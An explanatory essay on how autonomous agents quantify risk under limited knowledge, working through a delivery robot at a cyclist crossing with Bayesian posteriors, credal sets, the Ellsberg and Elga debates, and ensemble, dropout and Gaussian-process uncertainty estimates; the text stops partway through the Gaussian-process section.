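# How autonomous agents can quantify risk when their knowledge is limited

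## Why limited knowledge is itself a source of risk

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses its own actions while carrying out a task, such as a delivery robot, a self-driving car, or a language model that runs commands on someone's computer. Nearly every agent acts on partial knowledge. Its sensors miss things, its experience covers only some situations, and it cannot see the plans of the people around it. Quantifying risk means putting numbers on the possible bad outcomes, how probable each one is, and how far the agent can rely on those probabilities. The methods come mostly from statistics, machine learning and decision theory (the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain).

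The reliability of the agent's probabilities is the easiest of these to neglect. Two robots may both have seen 5% of cyclists fail to stop for them, the first over 20 encounters and the second over 1,000. The first may be right to wait where the second goes, because its estimate is less reliable.

### The decision problem

In a set of lecture notes, Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, builds the problem from four parts. The *state* is the fact that matters and that the agent cannot see. The *observation* is whatever its sensors or records do show. The agent then picks an *action*, and the state and the action together fix a *loss*, a number for how bad the result is. (Simeone works with utilities, where higher is better; a loss is a utility with the sign reversed.)

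If the agent knew the probability of each state given its observation, the rest would be arithmetic. For each action, it would multiply the loss in each state by the probability of that state and add up the results:

expected loss of an action = sum over states of (probability of the state, given the observation) × (loss of the action in that state)

Expected loss is the average loss the agent would incur if the same situation came up many times. An agent that considers only this average takes the action with the lowest expected loss.

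The agent seldom knows those probabilities and has to estimate them from data. Bayesian statistics treats the unknown probability as another uncertain quantity. The agent starts with a *prior*, which spreads its belief over the possible values before it looks at the data. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior weight of each value by the probability of the data given that value, and rescales the products so that they add up to one. The result is the *posterior*. The agent predicts the next outcome by averaging over the whole posterior, which gives the *predictive probability*.

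### A robot at a crossing

A delivery robot reaches a crossing as a cyclist approaches. It can GO, with a loss of 0 if the cyclist yields and 100 if not, or WAIT, with a loss of 7 either way. The state is whether this cyclist will yield, and the observation is what the cameras show. The robot has logged 20 comparable encounters, and in one the cyclist did not yield.

The expected loss of GO is 100 times the probability that the cyclist fails to yield, so the robot should go if that probability is below 7% and wait if it is above. The obvious estimate is the observed frequency, 1 in 20. With that estimate, GO has an expected loss of 5, which is less than the expected loss of 7 from waiting, so the robot goes.

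Suppose instead that the robot treats the true rate as unknown. Let θ be the long-run share of comparable cyclists who do not yield. A uniform prior treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The probability of one failure and 19 yields is proportional to θ(1 − θ)¹⁹, so the posterior is too. This is the Beta(2, 20) distribution, whose parameters are the number of failures plus one and the number of yields plus one. Its mean is 2/(2 + 20), or about 9.1%. The expected loss of GO is now 9.1, so the robot waits.

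With 50 failures in 1,000 encounters, the frequency is still 5%, but the posterior is Beta(51, 951). Its mean is 51/1,002, which makes the expected loss of GO 5.1, so the robot goes.

| Encounters | Source of the probability | Probability of not yielding | Expected loss of GO | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 20 | observed frequency | 5.0% | 5.0 | GO |
| 1 failure in 20 | posterior from a uniform prior | 9.1% | 9.1 | WAIT |
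| 50 failures in 1,000 | observed frequency | 5.0% | 5.0 | GO |
| 50 failures in 1,000 | posterior from a uniform prior | 5.1% | 5.1 | GO |

The observed frequency, 5%, is the most plausible value of θ under Beta(2, 20). The average is higher because θ can lie much further above 5% than below it. After 20 encounters, 90% of the posterior lies between roughly 2% and 21%, and the robot should put the chance that the true rate exceeds the 7% break-even point at about 56%. After 1,000 encounters, the 90% range narrows to between about 4% and a little over 6%, and the chance that the rate exceeds 7% falls below 1%.

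With only 20 encounters, the robot's decision depends partly on its prior, an assumption that cannot be checked against the log. The uniform prior has the same effect as adding two imaginary encounters to the log, one failure and one success. Its average failure rate is 50%, which is an odd assumption about cyclists. A robot that starts from Beta(1, 9), with an average of 10%, arrives at an estimate of 2/30, or 6.7%, and goes. With 1,000 encounters, the two priors give 5.1% and 5.0%, so the choice between them hardly matters.

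We can argue against trusting the bare frequency without using a prior. Suppose the true rate is 10%, so that waiting is the better choice. A robot with 20 encounters will see at most one failure about 39% of the time, and if it follows the frequency it will then go. With 1,000 encounters, the frequency would fall below 7% less than 0.1% of the time. Simeone calls the general problem "out-of-sample disappointment", the chance that an action does worse than its data-based estimate. For a fixed action whose estimate is the observed average, that chance tends to one half as the data grow. More data make the typical shortfall smaller, but the estimate is still too optimistic about half the time.

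One way to judge the 9.1% figure is by *calibration*, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about one in ten of the events an agent gives 10% should happen. Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds. Simeone points out that a predictor that ignores its observation and always returns the overall average is perfectly calibrated. A robot that gave every cyclist the same 9% could therefore be calibrated and still be unable to distinguish a courier who is already braking from a child who has not looked up.

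An action is called "Bayes optimal" if it has the lowest expected loss under the agent's beliefs. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) stresses that the term does not indicate how well those beliefs match reality. Waiting is Bayes optimal for a robot whose beliefs are Beta(2, 20), but whether it is a good idea depends on how the cyclists actually behave.

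### Chance and ignorance

The crossing contains two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is what would remain even if the agent knew the true probabilities, and *epistemic* uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) illustrates both with a warning detector. An analyst may have a good estimate of how often the detector raises false alarms and still face aleatoric uncertainty about whether it will raise one today. Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate itself is epistemic, and experiments can address it.

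At the crossing, the spread of Beta(2, 20) is the epistemic part of the robot's uncertainty. If the robot learned that θ was exactly 5%, that spread would vanish, but the robot would still not know what this particular cyclist was about to do. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifiers, similarly states that exact knowledge of the true distribution would leave no epistemic uncertainty, even where several outcomes have a real chance of occurring.

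Keeping the two apart helps the agent recognize when a decision is hard because of something it could find out, in which case it may be better to find out first. The National Academies warn, however, that more information can increase uncertainty. In the crossing example, if the cyclist in the 21st encounter also fails to yield, the posterior becomes Beta(3, 20). Its average rises from 9.1% to 13%, and its standard deviation, a measure of its width, grows from 6.0 to 6.9 percentage points, so the robot is less sure of the rate than it was before the encounter.

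Some dangers exist for an agent only because it has not learned about them yet. Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and reward. They use the term "exploration risk" for results that are both undesirable and insufficiently explored. A result is insufficiently explored when the agent's confidence in its knowledge of that situation falls below a set threshold. Their example is a hole in the floor of a world without randomness. An agent with enough experience will never fall in, but a new agent might. In their scheme, this is the only kind of risk that changes as the agent learns, and enough knowledge can remove it entirely.

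The same uncertainty can be aleatoric (due to chance) in one model and epistemic (due to ignorance) in another. A coin toss is the standard example of pure chance, yet *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance. Similarly, a better camera might show the robot where the cyclist is looking, and some of the uncertainty it had treated as chance would turn out to be ignorance.

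Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that popular definitions of uncertainty contradict each other. Suppose a robot has concluded that cyclists at a crossing either always yield or never do. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but close to its minimum if it means the number of hypotheses remaining. They also describe a dispute over models that are too simple for the data. Some researchers count the resulting error as aleatoric because more data will not remove it while the model stays the same, and others object that a better model would remove it.

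Kirchhof and colleagues think the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty breaks down altogether for language-model agents. A user's vague request looks irreducibly ambiguous until the agent asks a follow-up question and learns what the user meant. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that two terms are too few for all the quantities researchers want to discuss. They propose starting from the decision and its losses, which seems right for an agent that has to act. The robot's doubt about θ matters because the plausible values fall on both sides of 7%. If WAIT had a loss of 40, the same doubt would make almost no difference to what the robot should do. The two terms remain useful as long as it is clear which model they refer to and what the agent could still find out before it has to act.

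### Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) drew an older and slightly different distinction, between three ways of arriving at a probability. One can calculate the probability of a roll of a perfect die, but has to collect statistics to find the probability of a building fire. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no group of similar cases to count, because the situation is so nearly unique. The manufacturer still forms an estimate, and also judges how good that estimate is. Knight held that action depends as much on this confidence as on the estimate itself.

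Frank Knight proposed using "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. A business that faces a measurable risk often enough can plan for the losses. A champagne producer, for example, knows roughly what share of the bottles will burst and treats the loss as a fixed cost.

Knight's uncertainty is narrower than epistemic uncertainty. The robot does not know θ, but it can quantify its ignorance with Beta(2, 20). Knight recognized this intermediate case too, writing that at best "statistics give but a probability as to what the true probability is". His harder cases arise when it is unclear which past cases are comparable. If the 20 encounters involved commuters on dry mornings and the robot now faces a child in the rain, it is doubtful whether the log applies. Knight noted that one can always form a class of similar cases by defining similarity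 loosely enough, and he thought real situations lay on a scale between the well-grouped and the unique. A Bayesian would still choose a prior for the child in the rain, while others prefer to use a set of distributions, known as a credal set.

Knight argued that in a single isolated case, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable. If so, ignorance does not always call for special treatment. The crossing example supports this for an agent that minimises expected loss. A robot that knew the rate to be exactly 1 in 11 would have the same expected loss as one whose belief about the rate is Beta(2, 20), and it would also wait.

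The difference appears when a robot makes many such crossings. Suppose it makes 100 without revising its estimate. If the failure rate were known to be 1 in 11, the robot should expect about 9 failures, with a standard deviation of about 3. Under Beta(2, 20) it should still expect about 9, but the standard deviation is between 6 and 7. The spread is larger because a mistake about θ affects every crossing, while luck tends to cancel out from one crossing to the next.

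### What the crossing example leaves out

This arithmetic assumes that the model is right, and in particular that one fixed failure rate covers every comparable encounter. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 encounters happened on wet days, when brakes work badly, and that all 50 failures were among them. The robot's posterior is narrow and centred on 5.1%, which is wrong for both wet and dry days. The expected loss of GO is about 50 on a wet day and close to zero on a dry one. Another thousand encounters with the same mix of weather would only make the robot more confident in the wrong figure.

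The example also allows only two outcomes for GO. The cyclist might swerve to avoid the robot and hit a pedestrian, but because nobody listed that outcome, it has no entry in the table of losses and the posterior gives it no probability. More generally, Fauriat (2026) points out in *The frame problem in quantitative practice* that leaving a factor out of a model does not widen the error bars. This is arguably the most serious of the three gaps, because evidence of an omission is hard to find in advance and no calculation inside the model can reveal it.

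Finally, Simeone assumes throughout that the agent cannot change its environment, so the cyclists in the example do not react to the robot. This assumption is reasonable for weather but much less so for people. Cyclists who learn that the robot always waits may stop yielding to it, and the robot's own policy would then have made the log out of date.

To produce a usable risk figure, an agent must first choose a way to represent what it does not know, then estimate that uncertainty from data, usually with a learned model. Where other people or machines are involved, it must also predict what they will do, including what they will do in response to its actions. It can then compute the risk and decide whether to act, learn more, hold back or ask for help. The figure also needs testing against what actually happens, because a robot can do the arithmetic correctly and still misjudge what nearby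 cyclists will do.

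## Choosing how to represent what the agent does not know

An agent can record its ignorance in at least three ways. It can list the situations it has not ruled out, spread one probability distribution over them, or keep a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that it treats as all possible. The choice can change the agent's risk estimate even when the data stay the same. From 20 encounters, the delivery robot can calculate an expected loss from going of 9.1 with one distribution, between 4.5 and 13.6 with a credal set, or anything up to 38 with a list.

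### Lists of possible worlds

The simplest way to represent what an agent does not know is to list the *possible worlds*, the states of affairs it cannot tell apart from the actual one. The agent knows a claim if the claim holds in every world on the list, and has to allow for any claim that holds in at least one. *The Epistemic Risk of Risk* (Assa, 2026) uses these two conditions to separate the risks that an institution can vouch for from those it merely cannot exclude.

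A longer list of possibilities means more ignorance. Tabatabaei and Jamroga (2023), in *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret*, quantify this ignorance with the Hartley measure, which is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. In base 2 the unit is the bit. In their example, a voter casts one ballot on two proposals and a coercer tries to find out how. There are four combinations of votes, so a coercer who can exclude none has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. If the coercer learns that the voter treated both proposals alike, two combinations remain and the uncertainty falls to 1 bit, although the coercer still knows neither vote. Tabatabaei and Jamroga count only worlds that differ on the facts of interest, so uncertainty about the colour of the ballot box does not raise the figure.

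This representation requires only a complete list of possibilities, whereas Shannon entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in information theory, also requires their probabilities. The Hartley measure equals the entropy when every possibility is equally likely. At the crossing, the cyclist either yields or doesn't, so the Hartley measure is 1 bit, but the entropy is about 0.44 bits if the chance of not yielding is 1 in 11.

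The Hartley measure would still be 1 bit after a thousand encounters if the robot could not rule out a cyclist failing to yield. With only the list of possibilities, the robot can apply the *worst-case rule*, which picks the action whose worst result is least bad. The worst result is 100 for GO and 7 for WAIT, so the robot will always wait for cyclists.

Assa objects to fixing this by ruling out any world whose probability is low enough, because a probability threshold does not behave like knowledge. Claims that pass the threshold individually can fail it together. Suppose that the robot accepts any claim with a probability of at least 90%. Under its Beta(2, 20) posterior, it accepts, for each of the next 20 cyclists, that the cyclist will yield. If it treated these 20 claims as settled facts, it would conclude that all 20 cyclists will yield, which has a probability of only 26%.

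### One distribution or a set of them

A single distribution keeps the frequencies that a list leaves out, and it lets the agent average, update and compare actions with ordinary arithmetic. But the agent must commit to a number even when its evidence does not point to one. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) gives three cases. In the first, a biased coin has landed heads in 83% of thousands of tosses, so the probability of heads on the next toss should be about 83%. In the second, hardly anyone has evidence on whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but 50% is clearly right. In the third, a stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag, and the evidence does not seem to point to any particular probability that the next object will be toothpaste.

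No number seems right for the bag. The robot's ignorance is less extreme after 20 encounters, but its choice still depends on a prior that it cannot get from the log.

A credal set lets the robot keep many priors at once. The statistician Peter Walley proposed a model that does this with one adjustable number, *s*, which sets how many imaginary encounters each prior counts as. With s = 2, the robot considers every prior Beta(2t, 2(1 − t)) with t between 0 and 1, where t is the failure rate that the prior expects. After one failure in 20 encounters, the predictive probability of another is (1 + 2t)/22, which ranges from 1/22 to 3/22, or from 4.5% to 13.6%. The uniform prior is the case t = 1/2, which gives 9.1%.

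The expected loss of GO therefore lies between 4.5 and 13.6. WAIT's loss of 7 falls within that range, so the set alone does not determine which action is better. If the robot applies the worst-case rule to expected losses, it compares 13.6 with 7 and waits. Walley's set does not entirely remove the arbitrary choice of a prior, because someone still has to choose s. With s = 1, the range would be 4.8% to 9.5%.

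Simeone builds a credal set differently, by starting from the observed frequencies and including every distribution within some distance of them. One such distance is *total variation*, which for two outcomes is just the difference between the two failure probabilities. To contain the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ, the radius can be

r = √[(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where k is the number of possible outcomes and n the number of encounters. With k = 2, n = 20 and δ = 5%, the radius is 0.33. The observed frequency is 0.05, so the set includes failure probabilities from 0 to 0.38, and the expected loss of GO could be as high as 38.

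| Representation | Loss of GO, 1 failure in 20 | Choice | Loss of GO, 50 failures in 1,000 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible worlds | 0 to 100 | WAIT | 0 to 100 | WAIT |
| Single posterior, uniform prior | 9.1 | WAIT | 5.1 | GO |
| Walley's set, s = 2 | 4.5 to 13.6 | WAIT | 5.0 to 5.2 | GO |
| Total-variation ball, 95% coverage | 0 to 38 | WAIT | 0.3 to 9.7 | WAIT |

The choices for the list and the two credal sets follow the worst-case rule. The losses in the last three rows are expected losses.

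### Why 13.6 and 38 are both correct

The two credal sets have different meanings. Walley's set contains the predictions of robots that start from different priors, and 13.6% is the most pessimistic of these predictions. Each prediction is an average over possible failure rates, so the true rate is not guaranteed to lie between 4.5% and 13.6%. A robot with a uniform prior would put the chance that it does at only about 55%.

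The ball has *coverage*, meaning that at least 95% of logs produce a ball that contains the truth, however the cyclists behave, as long as the encounters are independent and share one failure rate. This guarantee requires a wider range. In an exact binomial calculation, the chance of one failure or fewer in 20 encounters is at least 5% for any true rate up to 21.6%, so 21.6% is a valid upper limit with 95% coverage.

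The rest of the gap, from 21.6% to 38%, comes from the formula for the radius, which covers any number of outcomes and any true distribution. It does not account for frequencies near 5% fluctuating less than frequencies near 50%. Because the formula is loose, the ball permits GO only after about 5,500 encounters if 5% of cyclists keep failing to yield, whereas Walley's set permits it after about 100.

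### How often an estimate disappoints

Coverage is worth its drawbacks because an estimate taken straight from the data is too optimistic about half the time, as the previous section mentioned. If an action has true expected loss L, and L̂ is its average loss over n logged encounters, the agent is disappointed when L̂ < L. Each logged loss has mean L, so the error L̂ − L has mean zero. By the central limit theorem, the error divided by its standard deviation approaches a normal distribution centred on zero as n grows. Half of that distribution lies below zero, so the probability of disappointment tends to 1/2.

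For GO with a true failure rate of 5%, the estimate is too low in about 36% of logs with 20 encounters (those with no failures) and in about 48% of logs with 1,000. The estimate for WAIT is never too low, because its loss is always 7.

Choosing between actions makes the problem worse. Suppose the true rate is 10%, which makes the expected loss from going 10. A robot that relies on the observed frequency in 20 encounters goes only when it estimates that loss as 0 or 5, so every robot that goes has underestimated it.

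Simeone shows that a credal set with coverage 1 − δ limits the probability of disappointment to δ. For each action, the agent finds the largest expected loss over the set. It then takes the action with the smallest such maximum and reports that value. If the set contains the true distribution, the true expected loss is among the values the agent maximized over, so it cannot exceed the reported value. Disappointment is therefore possible only when the set misses the true distribution, which happens with probability at most δ. Choosing among actions does not weaken this guarantee, because the bounds for all actions hold at once whenever the set contains the true distribution.

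This guarantee protects against understating the expected loss, but it doesn't ensure a good decision. After 20 encounters, a robot that had to go would report an expected loss of 38, which is safe but not very helpful if the real figure is 10. Walley's narrower set gives no such guarantee. If the true rate were 20%, the set's upper end would fall below that rate in about 21% of logs with 20 encounters. According to Simeone, the least conservative choice for large samples is a set based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions.

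### Ellsberg's urn

There is a separate, fairly old dispute about whether a rational agent should ever use a set of distributions. Leonard Savage set out postulates under which a rational person acts as if every event had a definite probability. Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, replied that in some situations many reasonable people neither follow these postulates nor want to.

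His best-known example is an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are black, and the other 60 are red or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball, and each bet below pays 10 if it wins.

| The bet wins on | Probability of winning | Worst expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| black | 1/3 | 3.3 |
| red | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| black or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 3.3 |
| red or yellow | 2/3 | 6.7 |

Many people would rather bet on black than on red, but would also rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". No single probability distribution is consistent with both preferences. The first implies that black is more probable than red, and adding yellow to both bets doesn't change that, so "black or yellow" should still be the better bet. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), who survey the field, call this aversion to unknown odds ubiquitous.

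In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a formal theory that permits the pattern. The agent holds a set of distributions and judges each action by its worst expected result over the set. When results are losses, it chooses the action whose largest expected loss is smallest, the rule that produced 13.6 and 38 above. In the urn, the rule ranks black above red (3.3 against 0) and "red or yellow" above "black or yellow" (6.7 against 3.3), as people do. It would also make the robot's assessment of an action depend on the source of a probability. With Walley's set, GO has a worst expected loss of 13.6 at a crossing with only the 20-encounter log, against 9.1 where the failure rate is known to be 1 in 11. With a single posterior, the expected loss is the same at both crossings.

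### Elga's two bets

In a passage that Elga quotes, Walley held that when there is little evidence, beliefs "should be indeterminate, and probability models imprecise, to reflect the lack of information". On this view, even an agent with unlimited computing power would be mistaken to give a precise probability for the stranger's bag.

Elga thinks perfect rationality requires sharp probabilities, because nobody can say how an agent with imprecise probabilities should act. His argument uses two bets on a claim H, such as rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if not. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if not. The agent knows it will be offered both bets, one right after the other, and will learn nothing about H in between. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both is foolish.

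An agent with a sharp probability never refuses both bets. Bet A is favourable whenever the probability of H is below 60%, and Bet B whenever it is above 40%, so at least one is always worth taking. Suppose instead that the agent's probability for H is the whole range from 10% to 80%. The expected gain then runs from −$5 to $12.50 for Bet A and from −$7.50 to $10 for Bet B. Many of the rules proposed by philosophers and statisticians, including Walley's, make each bet optional. An agent following them may turn down both and forgo the $5 it was certain to gain by taking both.

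Elga argues that the obvious repairs have their own problems. An agent could bet according to the midpoint of its range, 45%, but then it would value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, and imprecise probabilities were meant to avoid that kind of precision. It could narrow its range after each choice, so that refusing Bet A leaves 60% to 80% and makes Bet B attractive. But refusing a bet is not evidence for H, just as putting on a raincoat is not evidence of rain. Or it could treat refusing both bets as an irrational sequence. But if the agent cares only about money, Bet B has the same consequences whether or not somebody offered Bet A first, so it is hard to see why the earlier offer should matter.

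In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded that the worst-case rule escapes this argument if the agent looks ahead. If the agent has accepted Bet A, it will also accept Bet B, because accepting guarantees $5 while refusing has a worst expected result of −$5. If it has refused Bet A, it will refuse Bet B too and end with nothing. An agent that foresees this takes both bets. Sahlin and Weirich defend the same rule in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Bradley and Steele (2014) argue more broadly in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about rational sequences of choices are too strong.

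I think the two bets are a good argument against leaving an agent's choice open but a weak one against credal sets. A robot's software has to return some action, so its designers need a complete decision rule anyway, and at least one such rule for credal sets survives the argument. Elga also allows that several sharp probabilities may be rational on the same evidence, so requiring sharpness does not settle whether the robot should start from the uniform prior or from Beta(1, 9).

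### When the agent would pay not to know

The worst-case rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information, as Elga notes in the errata. This is one of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's main objections to the whole approach in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009). Their 2008 draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, demonstrates the problem with Ellsberg's urn.

Suppose that yellow always wins and the player has to name either black or red as a second winning colour. Naming red guarantees expected winnings of 6.7, against 3.3 for black, so the player plans to name red. Before the player does so, someone announces that the ball is not yellow. The probability of black, which was exactly 1/3, could now be anywhere from 1/3 to 1, and that of red anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Black now has the better worst case, so the player switches to black. For a player who foresees this switch,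 guaranteed expected winnings are 3.3 with the announcement and 6.7 without it, so the player would pay up to 3.3 not to hear it.

*Dilation* is a purer form of this problem, in which an agent's range of probabilities widens whatever it learns. Suppose a fair coin flip determined which of two gates is locked, and the robot has a sensor that reports the locked gate. The sensor's accuracy is somewhere between 10% and 80%. Before the reading, the probability that the left gate is locked is exactly 50%. If the sensor reports "left", that probability equals the sensor's accuracy, so it is anywhere from 10% to 80%. If the sensor reports "right", it is anywhere from 20% to 90%.

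This can change what the robot does. Suppose choosing a locked gate has a loss of 100 and calling a human operator has a loss of 60. Without the reading, the robot picks a gate, with an expected loss of 50. After either reading, each gate has a worst-case expected loss of at least 80, so the robot calls the operator and loses 60, which is more than its expected loss without the sensor.

Siniscalchi answers in *Two out of three ain't bad* that an agent that seems to fear information wants to be able to commit to a plan. A theory of choice can do at most two of three things: allow every attitude to unknown odds, make each choice depend only on what may still happen, and ensure that the agent carries out the plan it first thought best. The urn player avoids the announcement to protect its plan to name red, and the announcement would do no harm if the player could bind itself to that plan. Al-Najjar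 and Weinstein had anticipated this defence in their draft. They argue that commitment makes sense against an opponent or an addiction, but that an agent troubled only by its own way of modelling uncertainty should change the model.

The defence works better for machines than for people, since engineers can fix a robot's whole plan in advance. The gate robot could follow the rule "ignore this sensor". It could also toss its own coin to choose a gate, which has an expected loss of 50 whatever the sensor's accuracy. Simeone notes that such randomisation can improve worst-case decisions but makes the agent act differently in identical situations.

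Fixed plans also have the awkward consequence that sunk costs can change a choice, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein illustrate. Suppose a player wins if the ball drawn is the colour they name, and can pay beforehand to make yellow win as well. At a price of 3, the player pays and plans to name red. At a price of 4, the player does not pay and plans to name black. Once the player learns that the ball is not yellow, the remaining choice is the same in both cases except for the money already spent.

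Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suspect that people bring to Ellsberg's urn a caution that is sensible in ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may be able to influence those odds. Nobody is manipulating the urn, so that reason for caution does not apply. Still, they grant in a later rejoinder that Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable in the first place. This gap is most serious when an agent has little data, such as 20 data points.

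### Which representation to use

A list of possible worlds suits problems where frequencies are unavailable or irrelevant. If someone is trying to extract a secret, or an opponent will pick whatever is worst for the agent, the agent needs to know what remains possible but may not need to know how common it is. The list also works well when the worst outcome is intolerable and a safe action has little downside. It works badly in traffic, where almost anything is possible, so a robot that guards against everything never moves.

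For frequent decisions with moderate losses, a single distribution is usually the best default. It uses all the data, is easy to update, and never gives an agent that minimises expected loss a reason to avoid free information. Simeone recommends it when the designer can defend a particular family of models, but warns that a wrong family introduces an error that more data will not remove. If the agent's only goal is to keep its loss below some level with high probability, it doesn't need a full distribution. It can use a *prediction set*, which is a set of outcomes that contains the true one with a stated probability.

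Credal sets are most useful when data are scarce, mistakes are serious, or someone needs a figure they can defend. Walley's set is a quick way to test whether the decision depends on the choice of prior. After 20 encounters it does, but after 1,000 the robot should go under every prior in the set. A set with guaranteed coverage is better when a regulator or an insurer will hold the operator to the number. The tightest valid set is worth computing, because a looser one can change the decision. With 50 failures in 1,000 encounters, the robot waits under the total-variation ball but goes under an exact binomial limit of a little over 6%.

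## Estimating uncertainty with learned models

So far the delivery robot has used one failure rate for all comparable cyclists. A real robot would more likely use a neural network that takes in the camera images, the cyclist's speed and the weather, and returns a probability that this cyclist will not yield. An ordinary network returns only that probability, so the robot can't tell whether an output of 9% is based on thousands of similar cyclists or none. With Beta(2, 20), the width of the distribution showed how uncertain the estimate was. *Uncertainty Quantification's Role in Metacognition* (2025) points out that collecting driving data for every situation is often impossible, so an agent needs some way to recognise situations it has not met before.

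Most methods for estimating uncertainty with learned models approximate a posterior over networks. They compare several networks that fit the training data and treat disagreement among them as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

### Splitting the uncertainty in a prediction

For an event with probability p, the Shannon entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0 when p is 0% or 100%. An agent with several models can split the entropy of their average prediction into two parts:

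entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the separate predictions + mutual information

The average entropy of the models' predictions estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information estimates the epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information is how much the agent should expect to learn about the outcome by finding out which model is right. For example, if a robot has two equally plausible models of whether a cyclist will fail to yield, the mutual information is zero when both predict the same probability and increases as their predictions move apart.

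| Model A | Model B | Average | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

GO has an expected loss of 50 whether both models give 50% or one gives 0% and the other 100%, so the robot waits in both cases. Finding out which model is right would help only in the second case, where it would show whether the robot should go.

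The same split works for a continuous posterior. Under Beta(2, 20), the total entropy of 0.44 bits consists of 0.41 bits of average entropy and 0.03 bits of mutual information, the epistemic part. Mutual information is only 7% of the total, even though the robot cannot tell whether the true rate is above or below its break-even point, which is also 7%. An agent's ignorance can therefore be harmful even when mutual information is low.

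The split also disappears if the software keeps only the average, so a robot that stores only "50%" cannot distinguish the two rows of the table. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) compares two uses of an ensemble. If designers plan to deploy one of several candidate models, disagreement among the models measures the designers' uncertainty about which to choose. If they deploy the average as a single predictor, the same disagreement becomes part of that predictor's entropy.

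### Deep ensembles

To build a deep ensemble, engineers train several copies of the same network, often between five and ten, from different random starting weights. For each new input, they run every copy, average the predictions and compute the mutual information, which measures how much the copies disagree. Training data constrain the copies to give similar answers where examples are plentiful, but the copies can differ more elsewhere. Ten networks need about ten times the computation of one, both in training and in use, though some of it can run in parallel.

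An ensemble gives poor uncertainty estimates when its members are too alike. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found this problem in networks that process data arranged as graphs, such as readings from sensors along roads. The members had different weights but computed nearly the same function, and their predictions still agreed when the test inputs shifted and their errors grew. Making the members more varied may help more than adding members. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) attached several output modules to one language model and found that five modules with different settings gave a better signal of epistemic uncertainty than fifteen identical ones.

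If the copies differ only in their starting weights and all train on the same 20 encounters, their disagreement also does not show how the predictions would have changed with a different 20. *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators* (2026) examines this problem in networks that learn to map one function to another. The error distribution an ensemble predicted for a single example could change considerably with its training dataset. Average error over a test set was much easier to estimate, but a robot at a crossing needs to know the likely error in its prediction for one particular cyclist. A common remedy is to train each copy on a different random sample of the data.

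### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step so that the network does not rely on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but in 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on. The agent runs the same input through the network perhaps 30 times, with different units switched off each time, and treats the 30 outputs as if they came from an ensemble.

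Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network, but every prediction takes many runs. The network must also have been trained with dropout, which is why Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, class it among the computationally demanding methods for large language models.

The main weakness of Monte Carlo dropout is that the spread of its outputs depends on the dropout rate, which an engineer chose. Suppose a network has a single weight and is trained to output 1, and dropout removes that weight on 10% of runs. The best weight is 1, so the network outputs 1 on 90% of runs and 0 on the rest. The standard deviation is 0.3 whether the network has trained on ten examples or ten million. Larger networks can partly compensate, but there is no general reason for the spread to shrink at the rate a posterior would.

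### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The designer chooses a *kernel*, a formula for how similar the outputs should be at two inputs, and the data then narrow the range of plausible functions near the points where the agent has measured something. At a new input, the remaining variance is

variance = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

where k(x, x) is the variance before any data, k lists the similarities between the new input and each training input, K holds the similarities among the training inputs, σ² is the measurement noise and I is the identity matrix.

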